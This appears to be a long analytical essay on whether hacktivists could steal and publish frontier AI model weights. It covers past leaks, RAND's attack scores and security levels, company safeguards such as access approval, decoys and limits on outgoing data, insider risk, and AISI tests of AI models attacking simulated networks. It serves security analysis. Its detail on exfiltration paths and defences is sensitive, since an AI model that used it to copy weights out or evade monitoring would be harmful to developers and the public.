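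Meta's LLaMA leaked without any known intrusion. In February 2023 Meta announced the language model and offered its weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download it through BitTorrent. The leaker was probably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* lists four versions, of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, which total about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The motive is unknown, but someone also asked Meta to add the BitTorrent link to its GitHub page for the model, and that request looks more like a prank than a protest.

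Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and tried to get the leaked copies removed. Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository that helped people download LLaMA, and GitHub applied it to that repository and its copies, 403 in total. Four months after the leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

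The miqu leak began on 28 January 2024, when an account called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its prompt format matched that of Mistral's models and that it scored unusually well on tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight less precisely to save space. A model of this size takes about 35 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, compared with 140 at two bytes.

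According to VentureBeat, Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral didn't demand a takedown, and this was probably the least damaging response available. The company had a newer model on the way and a reputation for openness to protect, and demanding removal would have annoyed its most enthusiastic users without getting the files back.

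In two of these cases, the developer had shared a copy of the weights and somebody passed it on. Frontier developers that keep their models closed do not send customers the weights, so hacktivists mostly cannot get those models this way.

### Whether outsiders have stolen a frontier model

No outsider is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft at all. That is too broad, because hackers stole NovelAI's weights, but it is true of the leading companies' closed models.

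Two incidents from 2026 are easy to mistake for thefts of weights. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and exposed source code and customer data, but the summary mentions no model files. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies extracted Claude's capabilities through networks of accounts. This method, called distillation, trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It can reproduce some of the existing model's abilities, but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

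### Free information

In 2008 the American programmer and activist Aaron Swartz argued in his *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* that publishers had locked up the world's scientific and cultural heritage. He told students, librarians and others with access to academic journals that they had a duty to copy the articles and share them with everyone else. He regarded this as civil disobedience against unjust laws, and rejected the comparison between copying and theft because the original owner still has the work. US prosecutors charged him in 2011 over bulk downloads of academic articles from the archive JSTOR. He died in 2013, before trial.

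Part of this argument applies well to model weights. Developers trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, often without permission, and now charge for access. In the discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, one user complained about copies of the leaked NovelAI model, and another replied that NovelAI had taken artists' work to train it. Some of miqu's users were equally political. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a thread about whether Hugging Face should remove the model, one wrote that "keeping miqu up is a statement" against locking such technology in a corporate vault.

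The analogy is weaker in what people receive. Anyone who can read a journal article gains from a free copy, but model weights do not contain the training texts in readable form, and only people with suitable hardware can use them. Those people can have the model write scams or malware as well as explain scientific papers. Swartz did not have to consider that problem in his manifesto, because a journal article does not carry out instructions.

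A leak also gives people unequal access. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that criminals would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would obey Meta's terms. Stanford researchers who had adapted LLaMA, for example, held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The commentary still favours openness, but its example is a good argument for persuading a company to publish its weights rather than publishing them illegally. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly complained to CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who looked for it.

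### Breaking a monopoly

A hacktivist who thinks one company has too much power might publish its model so that others can compete. The NovelAI leak is the best evidence of how publishing a model affects a market. Zhang and colleagues studied 197,068 orders on a Chinese platform where customers commission artists. Before the leak, Chinese users had little access to image generators, and the stolen model made only anime pictures. The researchers therefore compared orders for anime character paintings with orders for wallpaper, before and after the leak in October 2022.

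The average price of the anime paintings fell by 64% relative to the comparison group, while the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%. Cheap personal commissions accounted for most of the growth. Artists who had joined before the leak received 97% of the orders afterwards, so new competitors using the free model did not displace them. Other image generators were also improving during these months, which may explain some of the effect.

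The leak made a capability cheap, but the study did not measure NovelAI's sales, so it does not show that the leak ruined the company. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to protect such models, cites NovelAI as a case in which a developer can lose practical control over what others do with its work. The developer loses control over one version, but it keeps its staff, computing power and customers, and can train a better model. Rivals cannot openly build a business on stolen weights without risking a lawsuit, and a large company's customers would also worry about lawsuits.

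Supporters of the LLaMA leak can claim a bigger success. Researchers built many other models from LLaMA, and one participant in the miqu thread said that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak. But Meta already had reasons to favour openness. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have sped up a change Meta already wanted to make. A company whose income depends on keeping its model closed would be much more likely to respond to a leak by tightening its security.

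### Exposing hidden behaviour

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, test it without the company's filters, and run it as often as they like without the company knowing. They might find something that the company's public service hides, such as a bias the developer denied or a trigger that changes the model's behavior. The senators acknowledged in their letter that open access can help a larger community find and fix a model's weaknesses.

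This motive is respectable but hard to satisfy by publishing weights. Finding deliberately hidden behaviour in a large model takes expertise, and even a clear result may not show whether the company intended it. A memo ordering the behaviour would settle the question much faster. The Suno breach showed directly that the company had collected millions of songs and lyrics from sites such as YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. Someone with only a music generator's weights would have to infer from its output where the training data came from.

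If investigating a model required its weights, a few specialists could examine them without the public having a copy. A hacktivist could approach such specialists privately, though reputable ones might refuse to work with stolen weights. Publishing the weights is therefore a poor way to get a model investigated, because it gives everyone a copy in order to reach a handful of specialists.

### Punishing the company

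Some hackers already want to punish people for using AI. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes a group that considers AI-generated art harmful to creative industries. The group distributed a malicious extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, and the extension appeared to steal users' login details. The group attacked people who use image generators and did not give anyone a better one.

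Publishing a company's image model would hurt the company, but it would also let anyone make the pictures for free. The NovelAI leak lowered the price of commissions, though established artists made up for it by selling more of them. Opponents of AI art who want to punish a company without helping its product spread would do better to disrupt the service or leak embarrassing email.

Hacktivists who object to one company but not to AI itself have a more coherent reason to publish that company's model weights. A closed frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and part of its value comes from exclusivity. Publishing the weights would therefore do the company some damage. How much depends on whether customers are paying for the weights or for a reliable service that runs them, and most businesses want the service.

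### Why safety campaigners have reason not to publish

People who oppose frontier AI because they think it is dangerous have the strongest reason not to steal and publish model weights. Publishing them would give the capability they fear to people the developer would have refused to serve. Those people could also train away the model's refusals for far less than the model cost to build.

The campaigners could not reverse their decision either. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says in its report on open-weight models that developers cannot withdraw weights once people have downloaded them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". If somebody discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer of a closed model can restrict it, but nobody can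 restrict it in every copy of a published model. After the LLaMA leak, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that every widely distributed model was another gamble, because no one knew everything these models could do.

The record so far partly supports the other side. LLaMA's leak did not lead to a known catastrophe, and *Runaway LLaMA* argued at the time that earlier open models had done far more good than harm. But harm did follow some releases. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, 4chan users reportedly obtained Stable Diffusion before its planned publication in August 2022 and used it to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety when models keep getting more capable. Releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks would be more dangerous than releasing LLaMA,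 which could write a fraudulent letter.

A campaigner might reply that a leak would shock governments into acting. Fortune (2023) reported that some advocates of open research hoped the LLaMA leak would push developers to adopt safeguards. But a leak large enough to frighten governments would probably have to do much of the harm that the campaigner wanted to prevent. The campaigner might instead hope to ruin the economics of frontier AI, since investors would hesitate to pay for a model that soon became free. This hope looks weak, because open-weight models already catch up with closed ones within months, and investors have kept paying for new models.

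### Proving a theft without releasing the model

A campaigner could show that a company had failed to protect its model without publishing the model. The NovelAI hackers included in their leak a hash of every file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, so that people could check their copies. In principle, someone could publish only the hashes of stolen weights. The company could compare them with its own files, but nobody could use them to run the model. A tiny sample of the weights would serve the same purpose.

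The public has nothing to compare the hashes with, so if the company denied the match or said nothing, outsiders would have to trust a regulator or an independent expert with access to the original. Hacktivists have exaggerated so often that journalists would be right to be sceptical. A company could also have good reasons to stay silent at first, such as a police investigation.

Even a successful demonstration would leave a stolen copy with people who would probably guard it less well than the company. A criminal or a state could take it from them, and they could never prove that they had deleted every copy. If they stayed silent and then made a demand, it would look like extortion. They could avoid most of these dangers by showing that they can reach the weights without copying them, which would make nearly the same point about security. This would still be a crime without the company's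 permission, but it is the only version of the act reasonably consistent with a fear of powerful AI.

### Who could run a trillion-weight model

The leaked models spread partly because ordinary people could use them. NovelAI's model could run on a home computer with a good graphics card, and 4chan users said they were running LLaMA on their own machines. Because miqu and NovelAI's model were adapted from public models, much of the software for running them already existed. People got NovelAI's model working even though the hackers had not tried the stolen files in the usual programs and told them to "figure it out yourselves".

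A frontier model would be much harder to use. Suppose it has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, which is half the precision assumed earlier. The weights alone need

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes

of memory, and the model needs more to keep track of each conversation. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes. Seven of them hold 987 gigabytes, just too little, while a standard server with eight holds 1,128 and leaves 128 for conversations. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one would need thirteen for the weights alone. With 32-gigabyte gaming cards the number is 32, and connecting them well enough to get useful speed would be a project in itself.

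Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word. This reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next word may use a different fraction. Quantising the weights to half a byte each would cut the memory needed to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but that is still far more than a typical home computer has.

Cloud companies, AI developers, governments and many universities own servers that can run a large model. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but anyone with a credit card, including a small business or a criminal gang, can rent one by the hour. Publishing the weights would therefore make the model usable by more than the largest organisations. Most of the public would still depend on somebody else to run it for them, which is the situation a free-information activist set out to end. NTIA observes that large models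 tend to run in commercial data centres, which gives legal demands more force. A hosting company could remove a public service built on stolen weights, though it might never notice a private customer running them.

### How quickly the weights would lose their value

A published model is most valuable when people cannot already download one as good. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. The gap has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found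 a longer lag in cybersecurity.

A leaked model stays ahead of free equivalents for roughly this lag minus the model's age on the day of publication. If an intruder broke in on the day a model was released and took 44 days to reach it, as long as Phineas Fisher spent inside Hacking Team, a three-month lead would shrink to about a month and a half. The longer lead in cybersecurity would shrink to between four and a half and five and a half months. An intruder who needed three months, the upper estimate for the final intrusion at Aeroflot, would publish a general-purpose model just as an equivalent became freely available.

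These calculations are rough. Benchmarks miss some of what makes a model useful, and an intruder might already be inside the developer's network when training finishes. The lag is also measured against closed models that customers can buy. Developers sometimes hold back stronger models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and stealing one of those would put the thief further ahead. If the thief published it, makers of open-weight models could learn from it, which might shorten the lag for everyone.

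Timing weakens the public-spirited reasons for leaking a frontier model. A student who wants a free tutor, or a researcher who wants to study how a model reasons, loses little by waiting three months for a legal alternative, but an attacker gains a great deal from having a better hacking tool before defenders have used it to find and fix their own weaknesses. A leaked model is therefore most dangerous during the same months that it offers something new, and the longer lag in cybersecurity makes this imbalance worse.

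### Who would host the files

Hugging Face and GitHub are the obvious places to put a model, but both are companies subject to court orders. When LLaMA leaked, Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload it. The site left miqu up while Mistral did not ask for its removal, and one user promised to upload it again if anyone took it down. A frontier developer would surely demand removal within hours.

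BitTorrent would be more durable, although a file stays available there only while enough people share it. Thousands would share a 4-gigabyte image generator. Fewer have a spare terabyte for a model they cannot run, though a few committed people could keep it available. DDoSecrets has the experience to manage such a release, but its members would first have to decide that publishing the weights served the public interest.

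Hackers who stole weights from an American company would face charges under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and probably for stealing trade secrets, which alone carries up to ten years in prison. An employee who leaked the weights without hacking could still face the trade-secret charge. Leakers may also be easier to identify than they expect. Mensch said that Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy of miqu, and a watermark unique to each customer can show whose copy was leaked.

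The legal position of hosts and people who merely share the files is less certain. Meta and Anlatan both relied on copyright, but lawyers dispute whether copyright covers weights, since an automatic process sets the numbers. Meta's claim was also awkward because the company was defending its own use of other people's work, a contrast that Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* noted. Takedown notices can work either way, because most websites would rather delete a file than defend it in court.

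A publisher might invoke free speech, as news organisations do when they print stolen documents on matters of public concern, but that defence would be weaker for model weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a US appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but still barred a hacker magazine's website from posting, or knowingly linking to, a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did without suppressing an idea. A developer would make the same argument about a model that can break into computers and would probably win, but by then the files would be on machines in dozens of countries.

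## What stealing a frontier model's weights would take

To publish a frontier model, hacktivists would first have to copy its weights from a company that expects attempted theft. RAND listed the attacks such a theft might involve, estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed at them, and described the defences that would stop each class.

### RAND's attack scores

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting old software to bribing an employee to a military takeover. RAND usually included an attack only if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system. It made exceptions for some attacks on AI software that most experts thought likely to appear, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public proof.

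Experts then estimated the chance that a single operation from each class, OC1 to OC5, would succeed at each attack. RAND scored these chances from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Most experts commented on only some of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the scores are a rough consensus rather than an average.

The imagined victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if most of the work remains. A high score therefore doesn't mean a group would probably succeed in stealing a frontier model's weights.

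The table gives the scores for the kinds of attack seen in the hacktivist cases. RAND did not study these cases, so the matches are approximate.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | Similar hacktivist case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | HBGary Inc.'s support server |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | Phineas Fisher's claim about Hacking Team |
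| Tricking people | 3 | 4 | 5 | The administrator of rootkit.com |
| Using exposed logins | 3 | 3 | 4 | Passwords saved in browsers at the Russian bank PSCB |
| Expanding access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | Jeremy Hammond at Stratfor |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | Hacking Team's backups |
| Going through a service or equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | Aeroflot's app developer |
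| Going through a vendor that holds the target's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | The marketing company that ran police websites |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | The journalist who supplied a Tribune Company login |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of exploiting a known flaw or tricking an employee. The later stages are harder. A lone professional in the OC2 category has only a 20–40% chance of finding a poorly protected copy of the weights, assuming the victim has ordinary defences.

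The biggest difference between OC2 and OC3 is bribery, where the score rises from 1 to 4. However, RAND scored the most capable attackers in each class, and OC3 includes criminal syndicates that can spend up to a million dollars on one operation. The Cyber Partisans may belong in OC3 because of their persistence, but nothing suggests that they could bribe people as well as a syndicate.

Some hacktivists have succeeded at attacks that RAND scores at 1 for their class. These successes are consistent with that score, which allows up to one success in five attempts, and failed attempts rarely become public. The experts disagreed more about suppliers and human sources than about digital attacks, so the low scores for bribery are less certain than the high ones for unpatched software.

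### Five levels of protection

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack the defence is meant to stop.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what RAND adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
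| SL1 | Most amateurs | Regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, a log of who opens sensitive files | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, tests by outside experts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, software that limits copying, decoys | Two |
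| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network except where the model serves users, strict supervision of everyone with access | Eight |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most in defending against hacktivists, since none of the groups compared earlier rates above OC3. SL2 is mostly good practice applied everywhere. At SL3, defenders must assume the attacker already has something unexpected, such as a zero-day, an employee's help or better knowledge of the system than the people who built it. They therefore need a second layer of security that still works when the first fails.

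RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more protection and others slightly less, and disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

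A company that defends well against one kind of attack may still lose its weights to another. Better software updates, for example, don't prevent bribery. RAND therefore advises companies to implement all the measures at one security level before spending heavily on the next.

### How companies guard the weights

Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3 describes the main protections among more than 100 new controls. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, and is meant to provide less protection against insiders.

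The simplest protection is to keep few copies of the weights, all in known places. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other defences, because security staff cannot monitor a copy they do not know about. RAND also recommends giving staff software that lets them run the model but not copy the weights. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to give its researchers such tools. An intruder who took over one of these researchers' computers, as Fisher took over those of Hacking Team's administrators, could query the model like any customer but would not have the weights. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview in 2026 did not take its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

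Anthropic also requires a second person's approval before anyone gets direct access to the weights. The employee requesting access must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires after a limited time. A thief therefore can't reach the weights with one stolen account alone. At HBGary Federal, by contrast, one executive's reused password opened the whole company's email.

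Anthropic employees' computers run only approved software. The company says this control, with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malicious programs. That covers much of what hacktivists use, since even the Cyber Partisans mostly adapt well-known tools. The intruders at Aeroflot installed about two dozen malicious programs, and this control would have had a good chance of blocking at least some of them.

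Decoys exploit an intruder's ignorance of the network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so anyone who does is almost certainly exploring where they should not be. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights. The 2025 report confirms that the company uses decoys but does not say whether any imitate weights. A hacktivist who spends weeks looking around, as Fisher did, would have many chances to open one.

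Attackers could get around these defences by stealing the weights from a supplier that protected them less well. Anthropic says that partners running its models must have equivalent controls, including access approval, logging and defences against insiders. It also admitted that its own protections were unfinished and said its next tasks included reducing the number of exceptions to them.

Anthropic's newer statements are more ambitious but less binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the February 2026 policy requires protection against insider threats. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further, naming SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. In the same month, however, Anthropic said it had not yet invested enough to stop sophisticated insiders. It calls the goals in its new safety roadmaps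 "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The public roadmap sensibly omits some details of current protections so that attackers cannot study them, but this also means that outsiders cannot check how much has improved.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that has reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk category, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. The rule applies even if OpenAI never releases the model. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing, including which measures OpenAI would add and when.

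Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. SL2 would suit lone professional attackers, but RAND did not design it to stop insiders or the best hacktivist groups.

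### Getting two terabytes out

Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of its controls. The company restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and it watches for unusual traffic, which it can block. Because the weights are large, the speed limit makes them slow to copy out, which gives defenders more time to detect and stop a theft.

The two-terabyte model considered earlier contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a fast business connection, the transfer time is

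16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days, a hundred times as long. The table shows how long copying the data from the hacktivists' largest thefts would take at each speed.

| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratfor | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
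| Hacking Team | 400 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Regional branch of Roskomnadzor | 817 gigabytes | 1.8 hours | 7.6 days |
| Two-terabyte model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Aeroflot, as claimed by the hackers | 22 terabytes | 2 days | 204 days |

At the lower speed of 10 megabits per second, the Aeroflot intruders' final stay of two to three months would have been too short to copy all the data they claimed to have taken. Fisher copied 290 gigabytes from Hacking Team in a day, which would have taken almost three days at that speed. But Fisher was in the network for 44 days, more than twice as long as the model would take to transfer. A limit on outgoing data gives defenders more time to notice a theft, but this helps only if someone is watching, and Hacking Team's staff would probably have missed a slow transfer too.

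RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Supporters thought companies could impose them without disturbing legitimate work, while critics thought they would be ineffective and would severely restrict normal use. For the servers that answer customers' questions, the supporters have a good case, because text is tiny compared with weights. If a server sends each user 400 bytes a second, which is faster than most people read, 10 megabits per second would serve about 3,000 users at once. Researchers who move models and large datasets between machines need far more capacity, so a strict limit would slow them down much more.

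In 2025, Anthropic described its limits on transfer speed as preliminary. It expected them eventually to become tight enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It has not published the speeds it allows, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

### How secure the companies are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in 2026 that frontier AI companies were broadly at SL3. If that is right, they should be able to stop most attacks by groups like the Cyber Partisans, and should be even more likely to stop attacks by GhostSec. The essay points out that some of Anthropic's controls go further, such as its strict control of approved software, which RAND lists at SL4. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are also a step towards SL4, though the company enforces them in the network, while RAND recommends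 enforcing them in hardware.

The same essay describes Anthropic's lapses in early 2026, including the accidental publication of source code, as signs of low baseline security. This is hard to reconcile with SL3, which includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The lapses suggest that a company may apply its security rules unevenly, and RAND's levels depend on applying them consistently. They do not prove that the weights were exposed, because a company can protect its weights very well and still be careless with its website.

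*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic is probably breaking its own security policy. Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by large cloud companies, whose staff can physically reach the machines, and the post concludes that Anthropic could probably not withstand an attack from one of these companies.

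Cloud companies design their systems to prevent their own staff from reading customers' data, so physical access to a server does not necessarily give someone access to the data on it. It is unclear how well this protection would withstand a determined attack by the data centre's owner. Hacktivists do not own data centres, so this uncertainty would matter to them mainly if they had help from someone inside a cloud company.

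Nobody has published an independent test that establishes which security level AI companies meet. Companies keep the details of their defences secret, and the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that those defences work, because competent thieves might also stay silent. SL3 is a plausible estimate for the best-protected companies, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

### Four steps and fifty attempts

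A thief must complete several steps in a row, which makes success much less likely than the score for any one of them suggests. Suppose a hacktivist group has a 30% chance of getting into a company, the same chance of gaining more permissions, the same chance of reaching the weights and the same chance of getting them out. The probability of doing all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

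Thirty percent is in the middle of the range for RAND's score of 2. A group that scored 4 on every step, or about 70%, would have a 24% chance of completing the theft. Raising the chance of success at each step from 30% to 70% makes the whole theft about thirty times as likely.

The weaker group's odds also look less reassuring if many groups try. If 50 groups each have a 0.81% chance, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

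1 − (1 − 0.0081)^50 = 0.33, or about 33%.

Real attempts on one company are not independent. Hacktivists share tools and read one another's guides, so a defence that stops one group will probably stop most of the others. After one group sets off an alarm, the company can change the stolen passwords, fix the flaw and look for similar intruders, which lowers the next group's chances of success.

In the extreme case, there is a 0.81% chance that the company has a weakness every group would find, and otherwise it has none, so fifty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The chance that at least one of fifty such groups succeeds is probably between 0.8% and 33%, nearer the lower end if the company learns from each attempt and nearer the upper end if it changes its systems so often that each group faces different weaknesses.

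The steps within one attempt also depend on each other. A group skilled enough to get in is more likely than an average group to manage the next step, which makes 0.8% too low. But a defender who notices the intruder at any stage can end the whole operation. RAND's scores already account for an attacker's ability to complete the earlier steps an attack depends on, so multiplying them would count some difficulties twice. The scores are also based on an average company's defences, and a frontier developer should have better ones.

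Fifty serious attempts on one company would also be a large number. The EU survey counted just under 200 claimed hacktivist intrusions across the EU in a year, most presumably against much easier targets. A few persistent groups are a better model of the threat than a crowd, and their chances depend more on whether they have help.

### Help from an insider

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 because that level is designed against OC2 attackers, who start with no access to the company and score only 1 for bribery and cooperation. But RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. Any of hundreds of employees may be able to copy the weights, even if the company is well protected against outsiders.

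The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose one employee in a thousand would leak them if they could. With 30 people who have access, the chance that at least one would do it is about 3%. With 300 people it is 26%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that companies must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Companies can reduce the conflict between limiting access and letting employees work with a model by using software that lets people use the weights without copying them.

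The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company involved documents. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while pursuing business interests in China. The copying lasted about a year, and Google discovered it only at the end of 2023.

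Ding's case shows that an employee can keep taking valuable material for a long time from a company with far better security than Hacking Team's. Ding was not acting for a political cause, however, and took documents rather than a frontier model's weights. Documents are easier to steal, and the uploads predate most of the protections described here, so the case is weak evidence of how an attempt on weights would go today.

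Two leaks from the US government are closer to hacktivism in motive. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010, including diplomatic cables and military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning wanted the public to see what the wars were like. Investigators identified her after she confided in a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who reported her. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, most of which President Obama commuted in 2017.

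In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance. He had worked as a systems administrator and said he took his last job partly to collect evidence. The NSA's director then announced that administrators would need a second person for some kinds of access. Anthropic now has a similar requirement for access to model weights. The United States charged Snowden with espionage, but he has lived in Russia since then.

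Both of them already had access, so they did not need a hacktivist group to break in. They needed someone to publish what they took, which WikiLeaks and the journalists did. They had evidence of conduct they considered wrong, in a form the public could read. An AI company employee with similar motives would have more reason to leak a safety report than model weights, which are a file of numbers. An employee who believes everyone should have powerful AI might want to release the weights, but could instead work for a company that publishes its models legally.

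How much such an employee could help hacktivists take weights would depend on the employee's access. An ordinary office worker could explain how the company works and which teams handle the models. Fisher needed a month to find the way to Hacking Team's source code, and an employee's knowledge could shorten a search like that. In the four-step example, an employee who made one step certain would raise the chance of success from 0.8% to 2.7%. Making two steps certain would raise it to 9%, about eleven times the original figure. The group would still have to get past the protections around the weights.

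An employee who can request access to the weights is a much greater danger. Anthropic calls such a person a sophisticated insider and does not promise to stop them under ASL-3. The employee would still need a second person's approval, have limited time, and leave records under their own name. The limits on outgoing data also apply to employees. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, which may deter someone who would otherwise expect to stay anonymous.

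The more access the employee has, the less the hacktivists contribute. With an office worker's help, the hacktivists would still do most of the technical work. If a senior engineer could take the weights alone, the group would mainly offer encouragement, storage and a way to publish. Such a theft would rate as OC3 but would provide almost no evidence of the group's hacking skill.

Finding such a person also takes more than a popular cause. An employee can let a research idea slip in conversation, but handing over two terabytes of weights means deciding to commit a serious crime and trusting strangers to keep it secret. The hacktivists have to trust the employee too, and a group offered help from inside an AI company cannot easily tell a sympathiser from an informant. LulzSec's members, for example, trusted Monsegur while he was working for the FBI.

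## Whether AI hacking tools close the gap

A hacktivist group that cannot find a trustworthy insider might use AI to do the work it lacks the skill for. AI models can now carry out long stretches of an intrusion on their own, and criminals and spies have used them against real companies. They help most with breaking into a network and spreading through it, and much less with staying hidden from the people monitoring it, which stealing model weights would probably require.

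### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model must attack on its own. The model has to chain many steps together and recover when one fails. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI built a 32-step attack route into it and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

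In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

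These ranges had no defenders, and setting off an alarm did not count against a model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But several of the hacktivists' victims, including HBGary Federal, had networks that fit this description.

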